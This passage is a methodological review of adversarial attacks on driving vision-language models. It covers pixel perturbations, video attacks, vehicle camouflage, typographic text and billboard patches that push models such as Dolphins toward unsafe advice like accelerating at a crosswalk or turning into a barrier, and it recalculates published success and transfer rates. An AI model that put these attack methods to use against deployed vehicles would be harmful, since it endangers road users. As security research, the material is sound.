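This doesn't show that DriveLM's decisions are robust, because its planning answers in DriveBench scored almost as well with a black image as with a real one. Some fixed-answer responses may also have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, cancelling out in the overall score. Checking this would require published answers to each question.

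CAD's lead over other attacks also depends on how the score is weighted. It beat AnyAttack on DriveLM by 2.3 points under the equal weights that Wang and colleagues used. With the usual DriveLM weights, which give the ChatGPT judge 40%, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points, not much more than the spread of a single result.

### The choice of encoder

Dolphins contains a frozen CLIP encoder, so the attack might work on it only because the substitute and the victim share that encoder. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly by using four other public image-text models as substitutes in place of CLIP. Dolphins' final score was 34.67 with CLIP as the substitute, 34.74 with BLIP and 35.10 with CoCa, but 39.94 with ALBEF and 41.45 with VLMo.

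They conclude that CLIP is the best choice, but its lead over BLIP is only 0.07 points. Repeated runs on Dolphins vary by about one point, so the first three encoders are practically tied. An attacker evidently didn't need CLIP to do this much damage to Dolphins. The choice of encoder still mattered, since VLMo achieved only a third of the effect. The tied encoders also harmed different tasks. BLIP lowered the weather score to 28.4, compared with 36.8 for CLIP, but left the description score almost six points higher than CLIP did.

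Wang and colleagues also used CLIP to make patches for 140 pictures of traffic signs and asked Dolphins how a car should respond to each sign. The judge score fell from 56.6 without a patch to 54.2 when the patch's sides were 10% as long as the picture's, and to 46.5 at 25%. The attack placed each patch at random, so some may simply have covered part of the sign. Testing a plain grey patch of the same size would have shown how much of the ten-point drop came from the computed pattern.

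### An attack on driving videos

Bin Jahlan and colleagues applied the same principle to video. In their method, STCA, two VLMs, Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA, first describe each clip. CLIP selects the three best descriptions and the 60 frames that fit them best. The attack then runs in two stages.

The spatial stage uses TCL, an image-text model built on ALBEF's architecture. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in each frame, and the attack changes only the pixels inside them to move the frame's vector away from the descriptions. The temporal stage uses LanguageBind, a video-text model that extends a CLIP encoder. Here the attack perturbs the areas where the boxes differ between neighbouring frames, to make the frames' vectors less alike and move the video away from its description. The paper says the attack maximises the similarity to the description, but this is probably a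 mistake, since that would move the video closer to it.

The stated budgets are 32/255, or 0.125, for the spatial stage and 16/255, or 0.063, for the temporal stage. The spatial stage takes 20 steps of 1/255, so it cannot change a colour value by more than 20/255 unless it starts from a random point. The temporal stage starts from the frames the spatial stage altered. If its budget is counted from those frames, the total change could reach 36/255, or 0.14.

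The table gives success rates in percent on 800 videos from BDD100K, a collection of driving recordings, and 85 scenes from nuScenes. FGSM and PGD used TCL as the substitute, apparently on the BDD100K videos.

| Victim | FGSM | PGD | Spatial stage, BDD100K | Both stages, BDD100K | Spatial stage, nuScenes | Both stages, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 25.2 | 47.2 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 83.0 |
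| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.4 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 18.1 | 36.2 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

These rates are based on word overlap, and there was no second clean run to measure how often the answers change without an attack. The FGSM rates are a rough substitute. Unless FGSM made the answers more stable, they are unlikely to change on their own much more often than they do under FGSM. Subtracting the FGSM rate leaves an effect of about 46 percentage points on Video-LLaVA, 49 on Qwen2.5-VL and 28 on Dolphins. STCA therefore probably changes what these models write, but the rates don't measure how many of the changes would matter to a driver.

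Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the gain from the temporal stage to the disruption of motion between frames, but the larger total perturbation could also be the cause. On BDD100K, the structural similarity between clean and attacked frames, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.93 after the spatial stage to 0.82 after both stages. A fair comparison would give the spatial stage alone the same total perturbation budget. With Dolphins, the temporal stage added nothing on BDD100K, and its 9.5-point gain on nuScenes amounts to eight scenes.

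The ranking of the victim models is also odd if success depends on similar encoders. Video-LLaVA takes its visual encoders from LanguageBind, so the attacker had access to an encoder similar or identical to the victim's. Video-LLaVA also generated some of the captions used in the attack. Yet the descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own encoder, changed more often, perhaps only because its wording varies more. The low rate for Dolphins, which Bin Jahlan and colleagues interpret as partial robustness, could likewise come from the uniform phrasing of a fine-tuned model.

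### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, also attack internal vectors, but change the paintwork of a vehicle in the scene instead of the camera image. They render a textured 3D car in the CARLA simulator from many angles and adjust the texture so that the victim's vectors for the painted car differ as much as possible from those for the original. The loss covers the vision encoder and the projector that passes its output to the language model.

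According to the abstract, the attack succeeds across various driving VLMs, but Dolphins is the only one named in the experiments, and the conclusion includes the admission that the attack still succeeds mainly in white-box settings. The results therefore don't demonstrate transfer, but they give some idea of what an attacker could achieve with only the encoder. A loss on Dolphins' encoder alone gave an average success rate of 38%, compared with 42% for the projector alone and 45% for both. Most of the effect could thus be obtained using only the part of Dolphins that comes from a public model. With better sampling of camera angles and distances, the average rose to 54% (78% for planning, 56% for prediction and 28% for perception).

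Kong and colleagues also ran a control that the video attack lacks, in which they painted the car with a random texture. The attack success rate was 0% on all three tasks, but the average of three text-similarity measures still fell from 1.00 to 0.60, while an LLM judge gave the answers 8.2 out of 10. The optimised camouflage lowered the similarity to 0.41 and the judge's score to 4.3. Harmless changes to the picture thus accounted for about two thirds of the loss in text similarity. This is a strong reason to distrust word overlap as a measure of danger, although these measures differed from the one used for STCA.

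Kong and colleagues also tried a perturbation spread over the whole image, computed with PGD on the victim model's own internal vectors. It succeeded in at most 8% of cases on any task. The paper reports an average of 7%, but the three published rates average 4.7%. CAD, by contrast, lowered Dolphins' score by 23% without access to the complete model. The two results may not conflict, because the budget for the digital attack isn't stated and one study counts successes while the other averages scores. The difference is still a reason not to assume that whole-image attacks on Dolphins are reliably effective.

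### Words placed in the scene

A typographic attack needs no gradients. The attacker puts misleading text where the camera can see it and relies on the VLM to read it. According to Bin Jahlan and colleagues, a 2024 framework by Chung, Gao and co-workers automatically generates false answers, adds language to reinforce them, and uses the text to mislead a model's reasoning about the whole image or one region of it. PG-Attack combines patches of deceptive text with perturbations confined to objects. STCA's spatial stage uses PG-Attack's perturbation technique without the text.

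Typographic attacks should transfer for a different reason than pixel perturbations do. They exploit the ability to read, which developers deliberately give to nearly every VLM, so they don't require the victim's gradients to resemble a substitute's. Changing the encoder or training on new driving data may therefore offer little protection, and a model that reads better might even be easier to mislead. A driving model also cannot simply ignore text, because it has to obey road signs.

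Zhang (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, calls text embedded in camera images a persistent vulnerability of driving vision-language-action models, newer systems that output driving actions as well as words.

Typographic attacks should be ranked separately from pixel attacks, because ε does not limit them and a person can see the text. They also need a control that adds neutral words of the same size, colour and position. This would show whether the model's output changed because of the words' meaning or because the text covered part of the image.

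### Why success rates on general models look so high

Papers on attacks against general VLMs often report success rates far above any in the driving studies. Many of these attacks are targeted, meaning they try to make the model describe something the attacker has chosen. AttackVLM moves an image's vector in a public encoder towards that of a chosen target and can refine the result with queries. *Chain of Attack* (2024) moves towards the target in a series of explicit steps that use the meaning of both images and text. *AnyAttack* (2024) trains a network on the 400 million images of the LAION-400M collection, without labels, to generate the perturbations. The trained network can turn any image into an attack aimed at any chosen output. The paper reports tests on five open models, including BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4.

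Zhao, Du and colleagues report some of the strongest results in *VCP-Attack*. With a budget of 16/255, smaller than CAD's, the attack had average success rates of 94.2% on seven open models and 83.1% on three commercial ones, including 95.6% on GPT-4o. It moves the image's vector towards several examples of the target and away from several examples of the true content. According to the supplement, Zhao (2026), it uses eight CLIP-type encoders at once. The average on open models was 92.9% with six encoders and 87.6% with four. On GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial models from late 2025, the average was 75.3%.

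The supplement also helps explain why one public encoder can stand in for another. It compares how the eight encoders arrange the same 1,000 pictures along the ten directions in which their vectors vary most. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.60 for these directions, 0.12 for the ten directions of least variation and 0.01 for random ones. The encoders largely agree on the main differences between pictures, even though they may use different coordinates. An attack that changes these differences is more likely to transfer than one that exploits a minor direction. This would fit the nearly equal results for CLIP, BLIP and CoCa on Dolphins, although the supplement didn't examine BLIP, CoCa or the victims' encoders.

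VCP-Attack's 95.6% and CAD's 29% loss on GPT-4o measure different things, so they don't show that VCP-Attack is three times as strong. VCP-Attack asks the victim for a caption, and another language model judges which of two meanings the caption fits better, for example a zebra or a cockatoo. The attack succeeds if the judge picks the attacker's meaning with the options in either order. This is a sensible test of whether the main subject of a picture has changed. But a driving question may depend on one small traffic light in a crowded scene, and a perturbation that makes the model mistake a zebra for a cockatoo may not make it mistake a red light for a green one.

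Success rates and score drops also can't be converted into each other without the individual answers, because a success rate counts cases and a score drop averages points. Suppose an attack reduces 20 of 100 answers from 50 points to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by 10 points and the success rate is 20%. If another attack takes 10 points off every answer without making any of them dangerous, the average also falls by 10, but the success rate could be zero.

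Changing the task alone can shift the result. *VEAttack* (2025), which targets only the vision encoder, reports a 94.5% loss of performance on image captioning but 75.7% on question answering. The definition of success also matters. Against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCP-Attack reports a success rate of 93.4% and STCA reports 84.2%. VCP-Attack counted a success when the caption leaned towards a chosen false subject, whereas STCA required only that the description share few words with an earlier one. Some studies report more than one measure for this reason. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a keyword-matching rate alongside the success rate for its attacks on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

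AnyAttack allows a partial comparison with driving models because two studies, which share several authors, also ran it on driving questions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it lowered Dolphins' score by 6.5 points and DriveLM's by 4.9, while AttackVLM lowered them by 3.9 and 4.4. In the 2024 ADvLM tests, AnyAttack lowered DriveLM's score by only 1.9 points and Dolphins' by less than one. The same method therefore appeared moderately strong in one study and almost harmless in the other, although both tested the same two driving models. Measuring VCP-Attack's effect on a driving model would require running it on driving questions at the same budget, with the right action and a dangerous one as the two meanings offered to the judge.

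## A simulator study of three architectures

Most of the attacks described so far altered the camera image. Fernandez and colleagues instead tested image patches displayed on roadside advertising against three driving models in the CARLA simulator. SAE, an engineering society, published their paper in April 2026. The researchers report transfer rates of 73% to 91%, far above the 23% to 44% that PGD and ADvLM achieved between DriveLM and Dolphins in the 2024 test. Their success rates support the claim that patches transfer, but their ranking of the models depends on a calculation error.

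### Two scenes and six patches

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) describe the same two scenes in more detail in a companion paper, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. They started with more than 20 driving models and kept those that use only cameras, have public code and differ in how they combine images with language. That left Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They excluded LMDrive because it also uses lidar.

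In the first scene, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. The patch fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter and takes up 5% to 7% of the camera image's width when the car is 10 metres from the crosswalk. The attack succeeds if the model recommends accelerating. In the second scene, the car drives at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane of a highway, with a concrete barrier to its right. The patch is on a large billboard, and the attack succeeds if the model recommends turning right.

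For each scene, the researchers made one patch per model, six in all. They repeatedly queried the substitute and adjusted the patch to bring the substitute's answer closer to a chosen unsafe recommendation. They then tested the finished patch, unchanged, on the other two models. They used no feedback from these victim models to make the patch, so the experiment tests transfer.

The researchers used only the substitute's answers, not its weights or gradients, so the results can't show how well a patch made with white-box access to the substitute would transfer. Such a patch would probably work better on the substitute, but it might fit that model too closely to work on others.

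Fernandez and colleagues put the number of queries at about 6,000 per patch. These would take a little over two hours at the speed Ma and colleagues measured for Dolphins. The count seems to leave out repeated views of each candidate patch, so the real number may be several times higher.

They ran five trials for each combination of patch, victim and scene, and took a frame every half second, which gave about 8 to 12 frames per trial. Their ASR is the share of frames in which the model recommends the unsafe action, whether or not a collision follows.

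### The success rates, recalculated

The table gives the published ASRs in percent. Each row is a substitute and each column is a victim, so cells where the names match show how well a patch worked on the model it was made on.

| Patch made on | Crosswalk: Dolphins | Crosswalk: OmniDrive | Crosswalk: LeapVAD | Highway: Dolphins | Highway: OmniDrive | Highway: LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
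| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 85.7 | 70.8 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 73.9 |

In both scenes, the patch made on each model fooled that model more often than the other two patches did. In the crosswalk scene, the average ASR was 77.4% for patches tested on the model they were made on and 64.7% for transferred patches. Keeping the model secret would therefore have lowered the average ASR in that scene by about 13 percentage points.

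Fernandez and colleagues say they use the source-normalised transfer rate, which divides by the ASR on the substitute. Five of the six crosswalk rates follow this rule. The exception is the LeapVAD patch tested on OmniDrive, where the rule gives 72.1/71.7 = 1.01 but the paper reports 0.85. That figure is 72.1/84.4, so the researchers seem to have divided by the victim's own ASR. The highway table has the same error, with 0.87 reported where the rule gives 1.01.

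Correcting the two cells raises the mean transfer rate from 0.815 to 0.840 for the crosswalk and from 0.833 to 0.854 for the highway. The top of the range rises to 101%, because patches made on LeapVAD fooled OmniDrive about as often as they fooled LeapVAD.

### Which model is most vulnerable

The slip matters more for the ranking of the victim models. Fernandez and colleagues score each model's vulnerability as the average transfer rate of the two patches made on other models. The table compares their published crosswalk scores with three recalculations.

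| Measure, crosswalk scene | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD | Most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as printed | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.814 | Dolphins |
| Score under the stated formula | 0.820 | 0.886 | 0.814 | OmniDrive |
| Target-normalised score | 0.835 | 0.773 | 0.911 | LeapVAD |
| Mean ASR of transferred patches | 63.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | practically tied |

The highway winners are again Dolphins in the printed scores (0.835), OmniDrive under the stated formula (0.897) and LeapVAD after target normalisation (0.922).

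Each score depends on the substitute as well as the victim, because the stated formula divides by the patch's ASR on its substitute. OmniDrive scores high partly because one of its two attacks came from LeapVAD, whose patch had the lowest ASR on its own model and so the smallest denominator. LeapVAD leads the target-normalised ranking because the patch made on it did not fool it much more often than patches made on the other models. Keeping the model secret would therefore have protected LeapVAD least. But a transferred patch would have produced the unsafe recommendation about equally often in a car running any of the three models.

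Two patches tested on the same victim can be compared directly, without division. LeapVAD's patch worked better than OmniDrive's against Dolphins, and better than Dolphins' against OmniDrive. OmniDrive's patch worked better than Dolphins' against LeapVAD. The order was the same on the highway. This supports the published claim that LeapVAD's patches transfer best.

The raw attack success rates (ASRs) contradict the claim that OmniDrive's patches transfer least. Their transfer rates are low only because the patches worked so well on OmniDrive itself. The raw ASRs also don't fit well with the paper's explanation that shared encoders drive transfer, because transfer was strongest between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, not between the two models the paper counts as CLIP-based.

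### What five trials can show

Each cell is based on five trials of 8 to 12 frames, or 40 to 60 frames. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent cases:

standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

With an ASR of 65% and 50 frames, the standard error is 6.7 points and the 95% margin is about ±13 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that margins calculated this way tend to be too narrow in small samples. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and still has a nonzero width when every case succeeds. For the lowest ASR in the crosswalk scene, 58.3%, the 95% Wilson interval for 50 frames is about 45% to 71%.

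Even this interval is probably too narrow, because frames from the same trial are not independent. If results within a trial had a correlation of 0.3, 50 frames would give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval would run from 33% to 80%. The 0.3 is an assumption, because the paper doesn't publish results for each trial, but the effect can be large. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error about three times larger.

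Differences between cells are even more uncertain. With 50 independent frames in each cell, two ASRs near 65% would have to differ by about 19 points for the 95% interval for their difference to exclude zero. The largest gap between two transferred patches is 13.8 points in the crosswalk scene and 12.6 on the highway. The average incoming ASRs of the three victims differ by less than two points, so the data can't support a ranking of the victims under any formula.

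The margins also leave out variation between scenes and between patches. All five trials show the same scene, so they provide little evidence about other crosswalks. They also use the same patch, and a second patch made the same way might work better or worse.

The published figures are surprisingly regular for such small samples. All nine ASRs are higher on the highway than at the crosswalk, by between 1.3 and 3.4 points. If the frames are independent, chance alone should make these differences vary by roughly eight to ten points. Nearly identical simulator runs could reduce the variation within each scene, but would not explain why two scenes, each with its own patches, give such similar ASRs.

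One highway figure, 74.3%, does not match a whole number of successes for any total from 40 to 60 frames. The researchers may have averaged the trials differently or used more frames than they describe. Publishing the answer for every frame would show how they calculated the figure.

Fernandez and colleagues tested whether the ASRs exceeded the error rates without a patch, using generalised estimating equations, a method that allows for similar results within a trial. This method needs many trials. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated medical studies and found that with six groups the method gave false positives 18.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A correction for small samples solved the problem. This matters little for the comparison with no patch, because the patches' effect is so large, but it would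 matter for any test of whether one victim is more vulnerable than another.

### Error rates without a patch

The tables in the transfer paper don't list how often the models recommend an unsafe action without a patch. In the companion paper, Fernandez and colleagues report 3.8% for Dolphins, 5.1% for OmniDrive and 6.3% for LeapVAD. If these rates come from five trials in each scene, each rate is based on only three to eight bad frames.

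The error rates may also not belong to the models named. An earlier SAE listing with the same paper number, *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), describes a study of Dolphins alone and gives its error rates without a patch as 3.8% to 6.3%. The companion paper attributes the 6.3% figure to LeapVAD.

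The uncertainty makes little difference because the models' ordinary mistakes explain very little of the result. Subtracting the companion paper's rates from the crosswalk ASRs still leaves transferred patches with an effect of 53 to 67 points and lowers the target-normalised transfer rates by at most 0.02.

A more serious gap is that the control trials had no patch. The protocol does not include an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern of the same size, which would serve the same purpose as random noise in a whole-image test.

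Two results make such a control particularly desirable. Patches made on LeapVAD worked about as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD itself. Patches made on one model and tested on another also did almost as well on average as a "universal" patch meant to work on all three, and slightly better on LeapVAD. The universal patch had ASRs of 64.3% on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. Several different patches therefore worked similarly well on models they were not made for. This could mean that the models share a weakness or that part of the effect doesn't depend on the exact pattern.

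### A rough check on repeatability

The companion paper uses the same scenes and models, so its ASRs show how much the results can change when the same group runs a similar test. The table compares them with the transfer paper's ASRs for patches tested on the model they were made on.

| Victim | Crosswalk, companion paper | Crosswalk, transfer paper | Highway, companion paper | Highway, transfer paper |
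|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 73.9 |

The largest difference is 12.6 points, for OmniDrive at the crosswalk. In the transfer paper, OmniDrive is clearly the easiest model to fool with a patch made on the model itself. In the companion paper, it has the lowest combined ASR, although the three models are within 2.5 points of each other.

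The comparison may mix two kinds of result. Fernandez and colleagues mention querying only Dolphins when they describe how they scored candidate patches in the companion paper. If they made all the patches that way, the companion paper's OmniDrive and LeapVAD results are also transfer results and should be compared with the 58.3% and 62.1% that Dolphins' patch achieved on these models in the transfer paper. The gap for OmniDrive would then be 13.5 points instead of 12.6, so its result is poorly reproduced either way.

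The transfer paper gives 76.0% as the crosswalk ASR for Dolphins, but the companion paper gives 76.0% as the combined ASR for both scenes and 73.1% as the crosswalk ASR. The earlier SAE listing also gives 76.0% as the overall rate. The researchers may have copied the combined figure into the crosswalk table. Using 73.1% instead would raise the transfer rates of Dolphins' patch from 0.77 to 0.80 on OmniDrive and from 0.82 to 0.85 on LeapVAD.

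### How long the effect lasts

An isolated wrong answer might do little harm if the car averages its decisions over several frames, so Fernandez and colleagues also report the share of frames in which a patch pushed the answer in the intended direction. That share in the crosswalk scene was 64.7% to 79.4% for transferred patches and 78.5% to 89.1% for patches tested on the model they were made on. They conclude that transferred patches can overwhelm safeguards designed for brief errors.

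This measure adds less than it seems to, since the ASR is already a share of frames. The new figures are mostly six or seven points higher, probably because the criterion is looser. A share of frames also doesn't show whether the bad frames were consecutive. If a patch succeeds in seven frames out of ten, the car could receive seven wrong answers in a row or a correct one after every two or three wrong ones.

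The error bars show how much the two victims differed, not how much a result would change if the test were repeated. For LeapVAD's patches, the paper gives a mean of 76.6% and a standard deviation of 2.8, which are exactly the mean and standard deviation of the two victims' values, 73.8% and 79.4%. Fernandez and colleagues say that transfer reduced the share of affected frames by 15.8 points on average, but the means they publish imply a reduction of 11.4.

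The companion paper uses a better measure, the longest unbroken run of frames in which the attack succeeded in each trial. Fernandez and colleagues report averages of 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or more than three seconds at half-second intervals. A filter that requires three to five frames to agree would not stop such an attack. Some of these runs may come from patches made on the victim model itself, so the averages don't directly show how long transferred patches keep working.

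The highway figures are also hard to reconcile with the described scene. The patch is visible from 80 metres away, a distance a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, which allows only seven frames at the stated rate. Yet the paper describes 8 to 12 frames per trial, and LeapVAD's average run on the highway was 7.8 frames. The car may have slowed down, or the researchers may have taken frames more often than they state.

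### Seeing the hazard and still giving the wrong advice

The companion paper also measures how often the models mentioned the hazard, by searching their descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" or "barrier".

| Victim | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch | Barrier mentioned, no patch | Barrier mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3% | 21.2% | 88.5% | 47.9% |
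| OmniDrive | 89.7% | 34.8% | 91.2% | 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 94.6% | 48.2% | 87.4% | 52.1% |

On the highway, LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of frames and recommended turning right in 81.7%. If both rates come from the same frames, it must have done both in at least 33.8% of them. The minimum is about the same for OmniDrive and 27% for Dolphins. In these frames, the model reported the barrier despite the patch but still gave dangerous advice. A monitor that only checks whether a driving model reports a hazard would therefore miss many of these failures.

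The word search may undercount how often the models missed the pedestrian. It would count "there is no pedestrian" as a mention, and its list of pedestrian terms includes "crossing", which could refer to the road markings.

### The share attributed to the vision encoder

Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of each model's vulnerability to its vision encoder, with shares of 79.2% for Dolphins, 81.5% for OmniDrive and 76.8% for LeapVAD. They call this a component attribution analysis, but they don't explain, in either their metric definitions or their test protocol, how they calculated the shares.

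The method matters because the parts of a model don't contribute separately. Suppose a tester replaces the encoder's output for the patched image with its output for the clean image. The language model then receives what it would have received without the patch, so the attack fails and the encoder appears responsible for 100% of it. If the tester instead keeps the altered output but substitutes a language model that it doesn't mislead, the attack also fails, and the language model appears fully responsible. The two shares add to 200%. Without a stated procedure, readers can't check a figure such as 79.2% or compare it with another study's, and it shouldn't guide a decision about which part of a driving model to strengthen.

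### Which findings survive

The recalculation does not change the finding that patches transfer. Even with the assumed correlation between frames, the interval for the weakest transferred patch at the crosswalk has a lower bound of 33%, several times any model's error rate without a patch.

The highway scene also partly makes up for the missing control. At the crosswalk, a patch could make a model recommend driving on just by distracting it from the pedestrian. On the highway, a distracted model would more likely recommend keeping its speed, which is safe there. Transferred patches instead produced a specific error, turning right towards the barrier, in 62% to 74% of frames. This suggests that the computed patterns carried over, although a random patch would be a better test.

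The results support neither the ranking of the victim models nor the encoder shares. The patches rank in the same order across victims and scenes, with LeapVAD's first and Dolphins' last, but each model had only one patch per scene, and the differences are within the margin of error. The study therefore gives manufacturers no basis for choosing one of these architectures as safer against an unknown attacker.

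The results don't establish a general transfer rate for driving VLMs, since they cover three research models and two simulated roads. *PhysPatch*, from a separate group (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), also presents a patch attack on driving models as transferable, so the finding that attacks can transfer doesn't depend on one laboratory alone.

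## Why transfer differs with architecture and training data

Two driving VLMs can differ in their vision encoder, how they combine images with text, the size and number of input frames, their language model and their training data. Any of these differences could explain why an attack works on one model but not another. In the driving studies, however, they nearly always vary together. Studies of general VLMs can change one part and keep most of the rest, so they provide better evidence about the effect of each difference.

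### The vision encoder

The image encoder is the strongest candidate for explaining why transfer differs, because every image perturbation has to pass through it. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested this by fitting LLaVA with different encoders while keeping the same language model. The researchers computed untargeted perturbations on each version, for captioning and for question answering, and tried them on the others. Perturbations transferred well among versions with CLIP-based encoders, and between two versions with large encoders from another family, but poorly from one group to the other. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports the same result and seems to describe the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

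The encoders in this test were all robustly trained, and ordinary ones may behave differently. The language models may also have been less alike than described. LLaVA's standard training updates the language model in its second stage, so versions trained with different encoders end up with different language model weights even though they start from the same ones.

The groups don't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Robust versions of CLIP usually start from CLIP's weights, and methods such as FARE and Sim-CLIP also keep the encoder's image vectors close to those of the original CLIP. Encoders in the CLIP-based group can therefore share their architecture, their original training images and the arrangement of their vectors, and any of these could explain the transfer.

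The other, more informative group probably consists of AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two encoders of different sizes. Both went through the same adversarial training, first on captioned web images and then on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Transfer between them suggests that encoders with different weights can share a weakness. But perturbations transferred poorly between the two groups, even though both had learned from captioned images in the manner of CLIP, so knowing that an encoder is "CLIP-type" is not enough to predict transfer.

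*Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which re-examines an attack designed to work across different prompts, also suggests that the encoder affects transfer. Targeted attacks transferred notably better between models with similar encoder architectures, such as from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, and success varied drastically between other models. However, InstructBLIP is a further-trained BLIP-2, so the two models also share a fusion module, which may contribute to the transfer.

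*Grounding-Driven Attack* suggests why an attack weakens when the encoder changes. It compares two encoders on the same picture. Several regions were important to one, while only a few small patches were important to the other. In a road scene, an attacker might put most of the perturbation on buildings and the road surface because the substitute model responds to them, while the victim model relies on the traffic light. The regions important to the encoder alone also differed from those LLaVA used while writing its answer, so an attack may miss the regions the victim uses even when both models share an encoder.

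It also matters which of the encoder's outputs the attacker changes. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each small patch, and most VLMs read the patch vectors. *VEAttack* derives an upper limit for how much an attack on the summary vector disturbs the patch vectors, relative to an equally strong attack on the patch vectors themselves:

relative disturbance ≤ (3 + a small term) / √(number of patches)

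CLIP ViT-L/14 normally divides an image into 256 patches, so the limit is about 3/16, or 19%. CAD compares the whole image with captions, so it presumably targets the summary vector. An attack on the patch vectors might therefore do more damage to Dolphins than CAD does, using the same CLIP encoder, and two attacks on one shared encoder can transfer very differently.

### Testing the shared-encoder claim

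Fernandez and colleagues conclude that shared encoders drive transfer between driving models. They count Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based but not OmniDrive, because it uses an "EVA-CLIP" encoder, and they report that patches transfer best between the two CLIP-based models. The table averages both directions for each pair of models. The printed rates include the two cells that the researchers calculated with the wrong divisor, and the last column uses their stated formula throughout.

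| Pair, scene | Mean ASR of transferred patches | Mean transfer rate as printed | Mean rate under the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and LeapVAD, crosswalk | 63.7% | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| OmniDrive and LeapVAD, crosswalk | 70.3% | 0.830 | 0.909 |
| Dolphins and OmniDrive, crosswalk | 60.0% | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| Dolphins and LeapVAD, highway | 66.8% | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| OmniDrive and LeapVAD, highway | 72.6% | 0.850 | 0.916 |
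| Dolphins and OmniDrive, highway | 63.0% | 0.770 | 0.769 |

With the formula applied correctly, patches transfer best between OmniDrive and LeapVAD in both scenes. The CLIP-based pair ranks first only in the printed rates, so the apparent cluster of CLIP-based models results from the calculation error. The corrected order is not firm evidence for a different cluster either, because the samples are too small to separate the pairs reliably.

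The labels are doubtful too. Fernandez and colleagues list OmniDrive's encoder as EVA-02-L in their comparison of the models but call it EVA-CLIP in the text. If it is EVA-CLIP, it is also CLIP-type, and the contrast they draw disappears. They also don't explain why LeapVAD, whose encoder they list as Qwen-VL-7B, counts as CLIP-based, and they don't report either encoder's training history.

Developers can derive an encoder from CLIP by continuing to train CLIP's weights or by training a new network to reproduce a CLIP model's vectors. Before grouping the three models, a tester would have to check the starting weights and training objectives of the Qwen-VL and EVA-02 encoders, and whether the developers of LeapVAD and OmniDrive changed these encoders again during driving training.

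A measurement could partly replace the labels. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* describes a way to check how closely an encoder's vectors match CLIP's. The researchers keep both encoders fixed and train a single matrix W to make this loss as small as possible over many images:

alignment loss = 1 − cos( CLIP's vector, W · the other encoder's vector )

They then test whether the converted vectors still work with CLIP's text encoder on clean and attacked images. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well, while networks trained for robustness on ImageNet alone did much worse. The researchers designed the method to choose encoders for new VLMs, but a tester could apply it to the encoders of OmniDrive and LeapVAD. A good match would not prove that attacks transfer, since the AdvXL encoders matched CLIP well but few attacks transferred between them and the CLIP-based group.

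Results for Qwen-VL add to the doubts about LeapVAD. *VEAttack* reports that perturbations computed on CLIP also harm Qwen-VL, but those computed on the adapted encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, another general VLM, hardly transfer. In the driving study, patches made on LeapVAD transferred better than those made on the other two models. If LeapVAD really uses Qwen-VL's encoder, the two results conflict, though *VEAttack* used faint whole-image noise and the driving study used visible patches.

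### How the model combines images and text

The fusion module determines how much of a disturbance reaches the language model. LLaVA's original design multiplies each image vector by a matrix, and for this case *VEAttack* proves a lower limit:

change reaching the language model ≥ σ · change in the encoder's vectors

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any change. If σ is 0.5, any change keeps at least half its size. The guarantee fails if σ is zero, because the matrix then reduces some changes to zero.

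A resampler like the one in Dolphins offers no such guarantee. It compresses many vectors into a few, so different sets of image vectors can produce the same output, and some perturbations may be lost in the compression. Others may do more damage than in LLaVA, because a small change can shift the resampler's attention to the wrong part of the image. The formula also covers only the size of the change, and a large change can leave the answer unaffected.

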